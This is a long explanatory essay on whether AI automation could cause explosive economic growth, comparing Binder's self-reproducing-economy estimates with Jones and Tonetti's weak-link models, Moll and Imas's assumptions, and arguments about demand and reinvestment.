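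One estimate of how fast robot production could grow after a sudden rise in demand is based on wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year until the Second World War raised demand, and then by a factor of 2.8 a year. Production of drones and artillery shells also sped up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. With similar increases, production of established types of robots, such as robotic arms, could double every 10 to 16 months.

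This is close to Binder's doubling time, but a single industry can double quickly by taking steel, workers and factories from the rest of the economy, as aircraft makers did during the war. In Binder's economy, steel and electricity have to double along with robots.

Denain and Rivière also find a bottleneck in precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's entire current output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, so Denain and Rivière expect the supply to grow quickly once there is demand.

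New factories take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At Binder's ratio of four workers per robot, 10 million humanoids could do the work of 40 million people, while billions of people do physical work today. Denain and Rivière leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

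The transition model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives broadly similar numbers of robots for the first few years, though it starts from an economy that AI can already run without people.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The most important assumption is that machines can replace workers completely. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since remote work already includes tasks that require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and later began using them for surgery, so machines have long been able to do skilled work when controlled well. But control is still the difficulty, and according to Denain and Rivière, most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

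Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His calculation shows how fast growth could be once machines can do the work, but not when they will be able to or whether firms and governments would let them.

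A related objection is that adoption will be slow, since firms have often taken decades to make full use of a new technology. Binder replies that this would only delay the explosion, and that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects firms to adopt AI workers faster than they adopted cars or trains, because taking on an AI worker resembles hiring a skilled person.

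Another assumption is that expanding an industry would take the same mix of inputs it uses on average. Averaging over broader industries seems to lower the estimate of growth slightly. For the United States, Binder gets 0.61 with 398 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.54 with 45. But averages can also hide a scarce component. Reducers, for example, would be counted as part of a much larger industry, and a part's price is a poor guide to how quickly its makers can expand.

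A reader raised this problem for advanced computer chips, which come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder, replying as djbinder, wrote that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. His reply is convincing for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but less so for the first few doublings, when chip factories would have to expand from their present size.

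Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, in effect assuming that imported parts would need the same ingredients and equipment as American-made ones. This is a serious simplification for products that the country hardly makes, but it matters less for the world as a whole, which can't import anything. He repeats the calculation for 17 other countries, using less detailed tables and assuming that labor is free. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have known problems. He had no reliable data for China, the largest manufacturer, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because its industry uses more labor and less machinery.

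The age of the tables probably matters less. If the self-reproduction rate has kept falling at its average pace since 1947, tables for 2026 would give a rate only about a tenth lower than those for 2017. A bigger concern is that the recipes describe factories in today's economy, while Binder applies them to an economy where machinery makes up 16 times its present share of output. Larger production runs could make machines cheaper, or shortages could make them more expensive. Leontief's accurate steel projection is weaker evidence for this use of the recipes, because American industry changed far less between 1945 and 1950 than it would in Binder's scenario.

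### From steady growth to acceleration

As in the simpler models, growth is exponential as long as the recipes stay the same, because the self-reproduction rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy. But if technology were frozen, the recipes would gradually get worse and growth would slow, because the expanding economy would use up its best ores and most accessible oil and need more capital for each ton of material. If all mining and drilling needed five times as much capital per unit, Binder's rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50. Steady growth therefore needs some technological progress to offset depletion, and accelerating growth needs more.

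Growth could also speed up temporarily without any inventions while the economy shifted from making consumer goods to making machinery, and again if firms replaced today's production methods with ones better suited to robots. Once those changes were complete, growth would settle at a new constant rate.

Lasting acceleration would require better recipes, most obviously for energy. At present, an economy that ran on solar power would need about 1.6 years of a panel's output to replace the panel and everything that went into it, which limits growth to 0.64 a year however good its other industries are. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter pointed out that no law of physics requires replacement to take that long, since plants such as duckweed can double within days.

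In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a solar power system for an economy that values speed over durability. Its thin panels last only one year, and some of its technology is not yet in large-scale use. The system could double every 16 days, counting storage, 1,000 kilometers of power lines, the factories that make the parts, and construction time. That limit applies only to energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might hold growth back more because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. Even with free energy, today's methods of producing everything else would limit the growth rate to about 1.5 a year.

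At the previous section's estimate of returns to research, the growth rate would rise by about 18% each time output doubled. An economy that started at 0.59 a year, Binder's figure after construction delays but before consumption, would be growing about five times as fast after ten doublings, and its doubling time would have fallen from 14 months to under three. Its output would be a thousand times the original level, and unless it used less energy per unit of output, it would need a thousand times as much energy. For an economy that started at the world's present energy use, that would be about three times what Binder's solar power system could supply if it covered all the land on Earth.

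## The case that growth stays in single digits

Binder's calculation starts from an economy in which machines already do every job. The economists Charles Jones, Christopher Tonetti, Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that growth could explode in such an economy. They expect much slower growth in the coming decades because machines will take over some tasks long before others, and the tasks left to people will limit how much the economy gains from automating the rest.

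### Infinite productivity with a finite gain

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive, as Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives), since they still have to decide what to compute and which hypothesis to test. US growth stayed at about 2% a year, although somebody who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted an unrecognizable economy, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes.

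Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a production function in which every task is essential. In a simplified version with two groups of tasks, E is the amount of work in tasks that machines can take over and H is the amount in all other tasks. Output Y depends on both:

Y^(−ρ) = sE^(−ρ) + (1−s)H^(−ρ)

Here s is the first group's share of all costs at the start, when E, H and Y all equal 1. The exponent ρ is (1−σ)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so doing more of only one adds nothing to output. When σ is below 1, tasks complement each other, and a shortage of one holds back output however plentiful the others are.

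Suppose AI makes the first group of tasks infinitely productive. Since ρ is positive when σ is below 1, E^(−ρ) falls to zero as E grows. With H still at 1, this leaves Y^(−ρ) = 1 − s, and therefore

Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

So the gain is finite, and it depends on how much the economy spent on those tasks beforehand. Jones and Tonetti consider software, which accounts for about 2% of US output, and cognitive work, which accounts for about a third if it earns half of what employers pay workers. The table shows how much output would rise if AI did either kind of work with infinite productivity.

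| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (their text gives the second gain as 18%). They cite estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers: about 0.3 in a review of many studies, and 0.4 to 0.7 in newer work. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ because firms can also switch tasks from workers to machines, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

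Information technology's share of US business income has dropped from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their costs on them as prices fell. The drop is therefore also good evidence that σ has been below 1, but the results in the table depend heavily on its exact value.

The gains in the table also hold only if nothing else in the economy changes. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could look for other jobs. If they doubled the labor available for the remaining human tasks, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would rise from 19% to 48%. If the economy could also build unlimited machines for the tasks machines already do, output would more than triple. The small figures are therefore a better guide to the first years after a breakthrough than to the possible gains once workers and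 investors have adjusted.

### Seventy years of automation

Total factor productivity, the part of output that additional machines and workers don't explain, grew by 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. To find out how much of this growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, they took over an average of 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

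From these figures, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. Capital earned about 35% of income, so this gap added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points a year, to productivity growth. That is slightly more than the whole increase, so all other sources together contributed nothing.

Jones and Tonetti reported in their January draft that the productivity of capital grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labor and all other factors combined. In the late March version, they lowered the minimum gap across industries to 3 percentage points, measured against labor alone.

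According to Jones and Tonetti, 87% of productivity growth would have been lost if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

The count of automated tasks is the weakest part of this work. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

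### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti then project growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. Higher output pays for more research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

In their fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year in 2030, approaches 10% in 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), include a newer simulation in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040.

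The fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are better read as years since the change began. Growth takes about twenty years to approach 10% and forty to explode. Even on these projections, growth stays in single digits for the next decade or two, though perhaps not permanently.

The slow case could also end in very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti summarize all the feedback in one number, Φ, which plays a similar role to the sum λ/φ + β in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, and the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, growth settles at

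g = Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. In the slow case, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, which gives a long-run growth rate of 19% a year, though the economy takes more than a century to approach it. If Φ were 0.90, the rate would be 9%. In the January draft, Φ was above 1 and growth eventually exploded. Both versions give similar results for the next few decades, so the slow start is a much firmer finding than anything about the long run.

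Jones's article is less definite than these projections. He thinks AI could plausibly speed up growth dramatically or prove to be an ordinary technology, and he expects something in between. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed from its long-run rate of 2% without inventions such as electricity and the computer, because new ideas tend to become harder to find. AI could be another invention of that kind, important mainly because it prevents a slowdown. Anthropic approached Jones about a job after he had finished the article, and he has been on leave from Stanford to work there since June 30.

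### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in that period and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They are very optimistic about AI's capabilities, and they show that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. But they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold:

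1. AI automates the whole economy quickly.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first assumption goes against much recent experience. Jones notes that self-driving cars completed a famous desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later most cars still have human drivers. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. AI that learns many kinds of work at once could spread faster, but it would still have to take over the parts of each job that are hard to automate.

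The second assumption is about how spending changes as automated goods become cheap. In a hypothetical economy, people initially spend half their money on automated goods and half on everything else. The supply of automated goods grows by 30% a year and the supply of everything else by 2%. With σ at 0.5, growth falls as follows.

| Year | Share of spending on automated goods | Growth of the whole economy |
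|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 8% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 2.2% |

The automated industries never slow down, but their share of the economy shrinks each year because their prices fall and people spend the savings elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that it can keep an economy growing at a steady rate even when automation is nearly complete.

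For growth to stay high, automation would have to spread to new products as fast as spending shifted toward them. Moll and Imas list several possible obstacles, including messy jobs, services that people value because a person provides them, and goods that need scarce physical inputs.

Automated research, the fifth assumption, could make technology improve fast enough to overcome some of these obstacles. But in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that research has weak links too, because physical tasks hold it back. Even in their most extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises worker productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They say this is probably a lower bound, because in their model new ideas don't lead to further automation.

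Moll and Imas go too far in requiring all five assumptions. Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year even with frozen technology, so it doesn't need the fifth. The assumptions also depend on each other. If AI sped up research dramatically, it would probably also speed up robotics, and with it the automation of the whole economy. Multiplying the five probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the chance of an explosion.

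Moll and Imas are more persuasive when they ask how much richer people expect to be in 15 years. An economy that doubles in that time grows 4.7% a year, which would already be remarkable. One that grows tenfold has to average 16.6% a year. Growth won't jump immediately, so later years would have to make up for a slow start. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, the economy would have to grow 6.1% a year over the next ten just to double within the 15 years.

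They have also bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would still win if it grew by 12% in one year, which would contradict their view, or if explosive growth began in 2034. The bet therefore tests only whether a very large acceleration comes very soon.

### What Anthropic's "extreme" scenario assumes

Korinek and colleagues quantify what fast automation would involve. They describe three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030 but don't say how likely each one is. The table compares the scenarios with estimates for mid-2026.

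| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people or firms use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
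| Productivity gain where AI is in use | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The third row, which is the product of the first two, has to rise 21-fold in three and a half years in the extreme scenario, or about 2.4-fold each year. Growth then reaches 15% a year. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of nearly 12% for this scenario. Anthropic says in *What will our economic future look like?* that such an outcome would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some outside reviewers regarded the scenario as a thought experiment.

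Korinek and colleagues let AI affect only cognitive work, so the scenario still reaches double-digit growth without any advance in robotics. They set σ at 0.5, higher than in Jones and Tonetti's model, and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. But the 15% is the growth rate while AI spreads through office work, and their model cannot produce the lasting acceleration that others predict. The model also stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out robots.

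### If people must still do one task in twenty

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to their different views of weak links. Binder's reply to the weak-link argument is that if people have to keep doing one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all move to that task, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects that somebody will probably have worked out how to automate the last task by then.

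A hypothetical economy has 100 workers and 20 equally demanding tasks, with five workers on each. Machines take over 19 of the tasks, and all 100 workers move to the one that remains. They can now do 20 times as much of it. If machines also do 20 times as much of each of the other tasks, output rises 20-fold.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give the same answer. When machines take over a share β of the tasks that people do, become infinitely productive at them, and all the workers move to the remaining tasks, the most that output can rise is by a factor of

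(1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

If one task in 20 still needs humans, β is 0.95. With a fixed recipe, where σ is 0, the ceiling on the gain is 20-fold, as Binder claims. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, it is 72-fold, because abundant machine work can partly make up for the scarce human task. Jones and Tonetti also give a formula for this case that implies a gain of only 3.6-fold, but it holds the labor in each remaining task fixed. Moving the freed workers into the remaining tasks multiplies that gain by 20, which brings it to 72-fold.

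So the two sides agree that the ceiling is high if only a few tasks resist automation. The next table extends the calculation to other shares and leaves out growth from other sources. The last column shows how fast output would have to grow to reach the fixed-recipe ceiling in 15 years, the longest period that Moll and Imas consider.

| Share of today's human work that people must keep | Ceiling with a fixed recipe | Ceiling when σ = 0.3 | Average growth to reach the fixed-recipe ceiling in 15 years |
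|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2× | 2.7× | 4.7% |
| One quarter | 4× | 7.2× | 9.7% |
| One tenth | 10× | 27× | 16.6% |
| One twentieth | 20× | 72× | 22% |

The first row matches Moll and Imas's baseline. Weak links alone would keep average growth in single digits for the whole period if people still had to do more than about a quarter of today's work. That threshold is somewhat higher if tasks can partly replace each other. If machines could soon do 95% of today's work, weak links would set too high a ceiling to keep growth in single digits. Other obstacles, such as slow construction, weak demand or regulation, would then have to hold it there.

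Binder's argument depends on workers being able to switch occupations. Many former accountants would have to become electricians or nurses, and Korinek and colleagues assume that office workers find such moves difficult, especially in the extreme scenario. The freed workers would also have to be in the countries where they are needed. Both problems would lower the ceiling for some years, though retraining could gradually raise it again.

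*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* similarly argues that the task that improves most slowly determines growth in the long run, but that partial automation can still bring a temporary burst. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes from simulations that explosive growth may occur in more situations than its researchers had expected.

### Will the last tasks be automated in time?

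An economy that doubles once a year grows 20-fold in a little over four years. If it reinvests only half its output and doubles every 20 months, as Binder calculates, it takes about seven years. The last tasks would have to be automated within that time, or growth would stall. Faster growth therefore leaves less time to automate them, although it also funds more research into how to do it.

At the average pace since 1950, machines would need about 175 years to take over 95% of the tasks that people still do, or about 70 years at the computer industry's pace. To do it in ten years, they would have to take over 26% of the remaining tasks every year, about 15 times the historical rate. Binder expects a speedup this large because he assumes AI that can do all cognitive work and control robots. Jones and Tonetti's data cannot rule it out, because the industry series end between 2017 and 2023,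 before the newest AI systems could have had much effect.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will match people at general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030 and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, but interprets Jones's slow projection as putting such robots in the 2040s or later. The early date rests largely on AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive tests, which Bayesian Investor assumes will carry over to physical work. That assumption is the least certain step, because robots must handle worn parts, awkward spaces and the consequences of their own mistakes.

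Growth also depends on which kinds of tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring closely resembles the work needed to build more factories. If care and teaching stayed human while machines learned construction and repair, Binder's physical output could grow explosively even as cost disease held down GDP growth. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* describes how automating steps of a complex job raises demand for human work as long as another essential step needs a person, and how automating the last such step reduces that demand.

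GDP data will take a long time to show which side is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slow projection, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never automates 3% of its tasks. A new count of automated tasks would be more informative, especially if people who know each industry checked ChatGPT's judgments. If machines kept taking over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, the count would support Jones and Tonetti's projections. If that share rose above 10% and included construction, maintenance and electrical work, the forecast of single-digit growth would be hard to defend.

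Wages could provide an earlier sign. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher, because physical work has become what limits output. If robots then removed that limit, pay for electricians and builders would start to fall even as construction boomed.

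## Who buys the output of an automated economy

Even if machines could do every task, people without wages could not buy much of what the machines made. Firms might then have no reason to run their machines, let alone build more. Moll and Imas therefore include buyers and willing investors among their five assumptions.

### Investment as a source of demand

Leaving trade aside, everything an economy produces in a year has one of three uses:

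Y = C + I + G

Y is output, C is consumption, I is investment in machines and buildings, and G is government purchases. A power company that orders a turbine is as much a customer as a family that buys bread.

An automated economy can buy its own output, while a single AI developer needs money from outside. Chip makers need robots, robot makers need steel, steelmakers need power plants, and all of them need AI. Each firm still needs customers, but these can be other firms that are expanding.

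The hypothetical economy from the first section has 200 units of machines. Each year it produces 100 units and loses a tenth of its machines to wear. Suppose that workers earn 60 before automation and spend it all, while owners earn 40, consume half and invest half. Machines then take over all the work, and wages fall to zero. The table shows two possible results, leaving out government.

| | Before automation | Owners reinvest half | Owners spend as before |
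|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all consumed | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners' consumption | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Investment | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Output sold | 100 | 100 | 40 |

If owners reinvest half of output, total sales stay at 100. Makers of consumer goods sell 50 units instead of 80, and machine makers sell 50 instead of 20. Output then grows by 15% a year, as before. After four years, the owners alone consume more than everyone did before automation.

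If owners spend only what they did before, firms can sell only 40 of the 100 units the machines could make. The owners' income is then 40, so they are no richer than before. With three-fifths of their machines idle, they have little reason to replace the ones that wear out, and investment would probably fall further. The equation still holds in this case, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend enough for the economy to sell all it can produce.

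Investment in AI already supports demand, according to Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). But the investment creates few permanent jobs. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, notes that an $8.2 billion data center employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running, while the same capital elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. He also argues that data centers are displacing other investment, in which case they add less to total demand than they cost.

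### Why owners might not invest

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a mild version of the slump in the last column. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, and the richest tenth of the population owns all the capital and saves much of its income. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and would let the economy produce 10% more.

If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output instead falls by 7%. Workers' income drops by about 12%, owners' income stays the same, and firms, expecting weak sales, don't increase investment. If the central bank keeps everybody employed, the same automation causes a boom, led at first by investment. The boom eventually needs lower interest rates to continue, and a central bank whose rates are already near zero may be unable to cut them enough.

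In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examines a much larger shock, in which labor's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar of income, and owners spend 20 cents. Prices fall by 30%, but people buy only slightly more because they already have most of what they want. In a version of the model without investment, output drops by 48%. In a version with investment, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at its old level. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, and calculates that output would instead fall by almost two-thirds.

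Full automation could supply those projects, because returns would no longer fall as machines multiplied. In the hypothetical automated economy, owners would earn 40% a year on each machine after depreciation. With returns that high, investment would be worthwhile even if interest rates were well above zero. The danger of a slump is greater during partial automation, when wages are already falling but machines still need some workers.

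However, the 40% return depends on somebody buying what the machine makes. If the machine makes parts for other machines, its owner has to expect other owners to keep expanding. Widespread pessimism could therefore be self-fulfilling, and investment can collapse much faster than spending on food or housing. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that disappointing returns could turn the AI boom into "a protracted investment bust".

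Weak consumer demand could also slow technological progress, which acceleration depends on. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes a "demand bottleneck", in which firms foresee a shrinking market and decide that automating the next task won't be profitable. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, likewise argues that automation raises investment's share of output and may leave AI innovators with too small a consumer market. But if half of output goes into investment, firms that buy machines are as large a market as consumers, and inventors can earn money by improving the machines.

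### "Robots Are Us"

An economy can also fail to reinvest because people save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, the economists Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs model an economy where people work when young and live on their savings when old. The savings of the young pay for the capital stock. The economy makes "corn", which stands for mass-produced goods, from machines and software. It also provides "prayers", which stand for personal services that only people can perform. As Imas's essay explains, automation can then make the economy poorer:

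1. Software starts to last longer, so new code is worth more. Programmers' wages rise, young people save more, and the capital stock grows.
2. Old code accumulates and competes with new code. Once a chess program beats every human, for example, nobody needs to pay for a better one.
3. Programmers lose their well-paid jobs and move into personal services, which pushes down wages there too.
4. Young people earn less and therefore save less.
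5. The economy can't replace all its worn-out machines, so the capital stock shrinks. This lowers wages and saving again.

In one simulation where young people save a fairly small share of their wages, national income rises by 7.8% at first but ends up 4.2% below its starting point. The capital stock falls by 65% and wages by 25%, although the economy has more software than ever. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

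The result doesn't depend on programmers or personal services. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda) finds that robots that produce goods without workers can temporarily raise output but then lower wages and consumption.

In the most extreme case, the old own all 200 machines in the hypothetical automated economy and want to sell them to pay for retirement. The young have no wages, so they can't buy them. If the old then consume all the output and replace no machines, the stock shrinks by 10% a year and halves in less than seven years. Reinvesting half the output would have supported growth of 15% a year.

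How likely this is depends on who saves. Fornaro and Wolf point out that the richest tenth of Americans own most of the country's capital, and assume these owners spend about one cent a year from each additional dollar of wealth. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that each dollar AI adds to share values raises consumption by about 1.6 cents. If those figures are roughly right, the people who would receive an automated economy's income already save most of what they gain, and falling wages would matter less for investment than they do in *Robots Are Us*.

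Owners who spend very little therefore strengthen the objection about a slump but weaken the one about a shortage of savings. If the owners in the hypothetical economy consumed only a fifth of its output and invested the rest, it would grow by 30% a year.

### How much would owners reinvest?

Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. In his calculations, growth is proportional to the share reinvested after replacing worn-out equipment. The next table extends this to other shares. Its last column uses his self-reproduction rate of 0.59 a year, which allows for costlier mining and construction delays.

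| Share reinvested | Doubling time, from Binder's 20 months | With costlier mining and construction delays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 13 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 28 months |
| 25% | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 10% | 8.3 years | 12 years |

An automated economy that added to its capital as slowly as the United States does now would be near the bottom row. Binder expects investment to rise once robots can staff additional factories. A robot that costs $30,000 and does work now paid at $30 an hour could earn back its price in six weeks.

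To estimate how much people would choose to consume, Binder uses a standard model in which a single planner weighs consumption today against consumption later. The best growth rate is

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2. Binder's growth rates correspond to ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5.

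With r at 0.59 and ρ at 0.1, the economy doubles every 17 months if η is 1 and every 34 months if η is 2. If people were so nearly satisfied that η was 10, doubling would take 14 years. The planner would still use every machine but would see little point in building more. Owners are also satisfied in the island parable, but here satisfaction slows growth without making sales collapse.

History gives some reason to doubt that people will run out of things to want. Imas uses artificial light as an example of satiation, because its price has fallen by a factor of about 40,000 since 1800 without an equal increase in use. One reader replied that use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. If so, people still spend about a third as much on light as they once did, adjusted for inflation. Imas also expects the rich to spend money on new products, such as life extension.

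As Erdil and Besiroglu argue, most people could also consume far more of the kinds of goods and services that already exist. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But unmet needs create demand only if the people who have them receive some of the economy's income.

### Owners who invest for other reasons

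Owners who don't want to consume more might keep investing because they want wealth or power. If the owners in the hypothetical economy always consumed 50 units and invested the rest, output would reach 264 units after five years, compared with 201 if they kept consuming half. Growth would approach 40% a year as their consumption became a smaller share of output.

cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, goes further and describes AI companies that buy from each other, acquire land and treat growth as their ultimate goal. This is consistent as accounting, and it answers the claim that output always needs human consumers. It also assumes that companies can keep their profits and pursue growth for its own sake, while today's shareholders can demand dividends.

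Competition could push owners in that direction. In Binder's example, two countries of equal size both have a self-reproduction rate of 0.80, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. At the same rates, owners who started with 1% of all machines and reinvested everything would own half of them in eleven and a half years if everyone else reinvested half. The habits of the most determined investors would then matter more than those of the average owner.

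Competition between states is a stronger reason to expect reinvestment than competition between firms, because a government that wants industrial power doesn't need consumers to buy its factories' output. But weapons can't be used to make more goods, so buying drones only keeps existing factories busy, while buying machine tools also enlarges the economy.

Firms that compete for customers still have to consider their sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each gain the full savings from replacing their workers but bear only part of the resulting loss in demand. With ten equal firms, nine-tenths of that loss falls on rivals. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, and better AI makes the problem worse. This competition speeds up automation but doesn't ensure that anyone reinvests the proceeds.

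### Wider ownership

Governments could address both objections by giving more people a share of the machines. Imas proposes a public wealth fund, similar to Alaska's, that pays dividends to every citizen. People could not sell their stakes, so even those without wages would have capital income. The dividends would support consumption, and the fund could reinvest what it didn't pay out.

The fund's effect on growth would depend on how much it paid out. If the fund owned half the machines in the hypothetical economy and reinvested half its income, as private owners do, growth would stay at 15% a year. If it paid out all its income and citizens spent it all, growth would fall to 2.5%.

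Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda also find that redistribution between generations can ensure that more productive robots benefit everybody. Fornaro and Wolf favor employment subsidies and lower taxes on labor. These policies would help while automation is partial but would do little once firms employed almost nobody.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, since that would require nearly complete automation, owners who wanted nothing more, and governments that did nothing. Weak demand could still push growth toward the low end of forecasts.

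### What the growth models assume

Models of an automated economy differ in who owns the machines, who saves, and whether firms can fail to sell what they could produce.

| | Who owns the machines | Who saves | Can weak demand leave capacity idle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Not specified | Society invests a fixed share of output | No |
| Binder | In effect, one planner | The planner chooses how much | No |
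| *Robots Are Us* | Retired people | Young workers, out of their wages | No |
| Fornaro and Wolf | The richest tenth | Owners only | Yes, unless policy prevents it |

The models that predict explosive growth assume that whatever people don't consume becomes useful investment. They calculate the physical return on a machine but don't account for whether its owner expects to find buyers for its output. Binder acknowledges that the planner in his model is a simplification, but argues that competition would lead real owners to reinvest at least as much.

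Once automation was complete, owners would probably reinvest substantially, because returns would be high and wealthy owners save most of their income. How much they would reinvest is far less certain, and in Binder's calculation that alone can change the doubling time from ten months to eight years. The transition is riskier, because the need for workers would still limit returns while falling wages were already reducing consumption and workers' savings.

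## What would mark the change from one loop to the other

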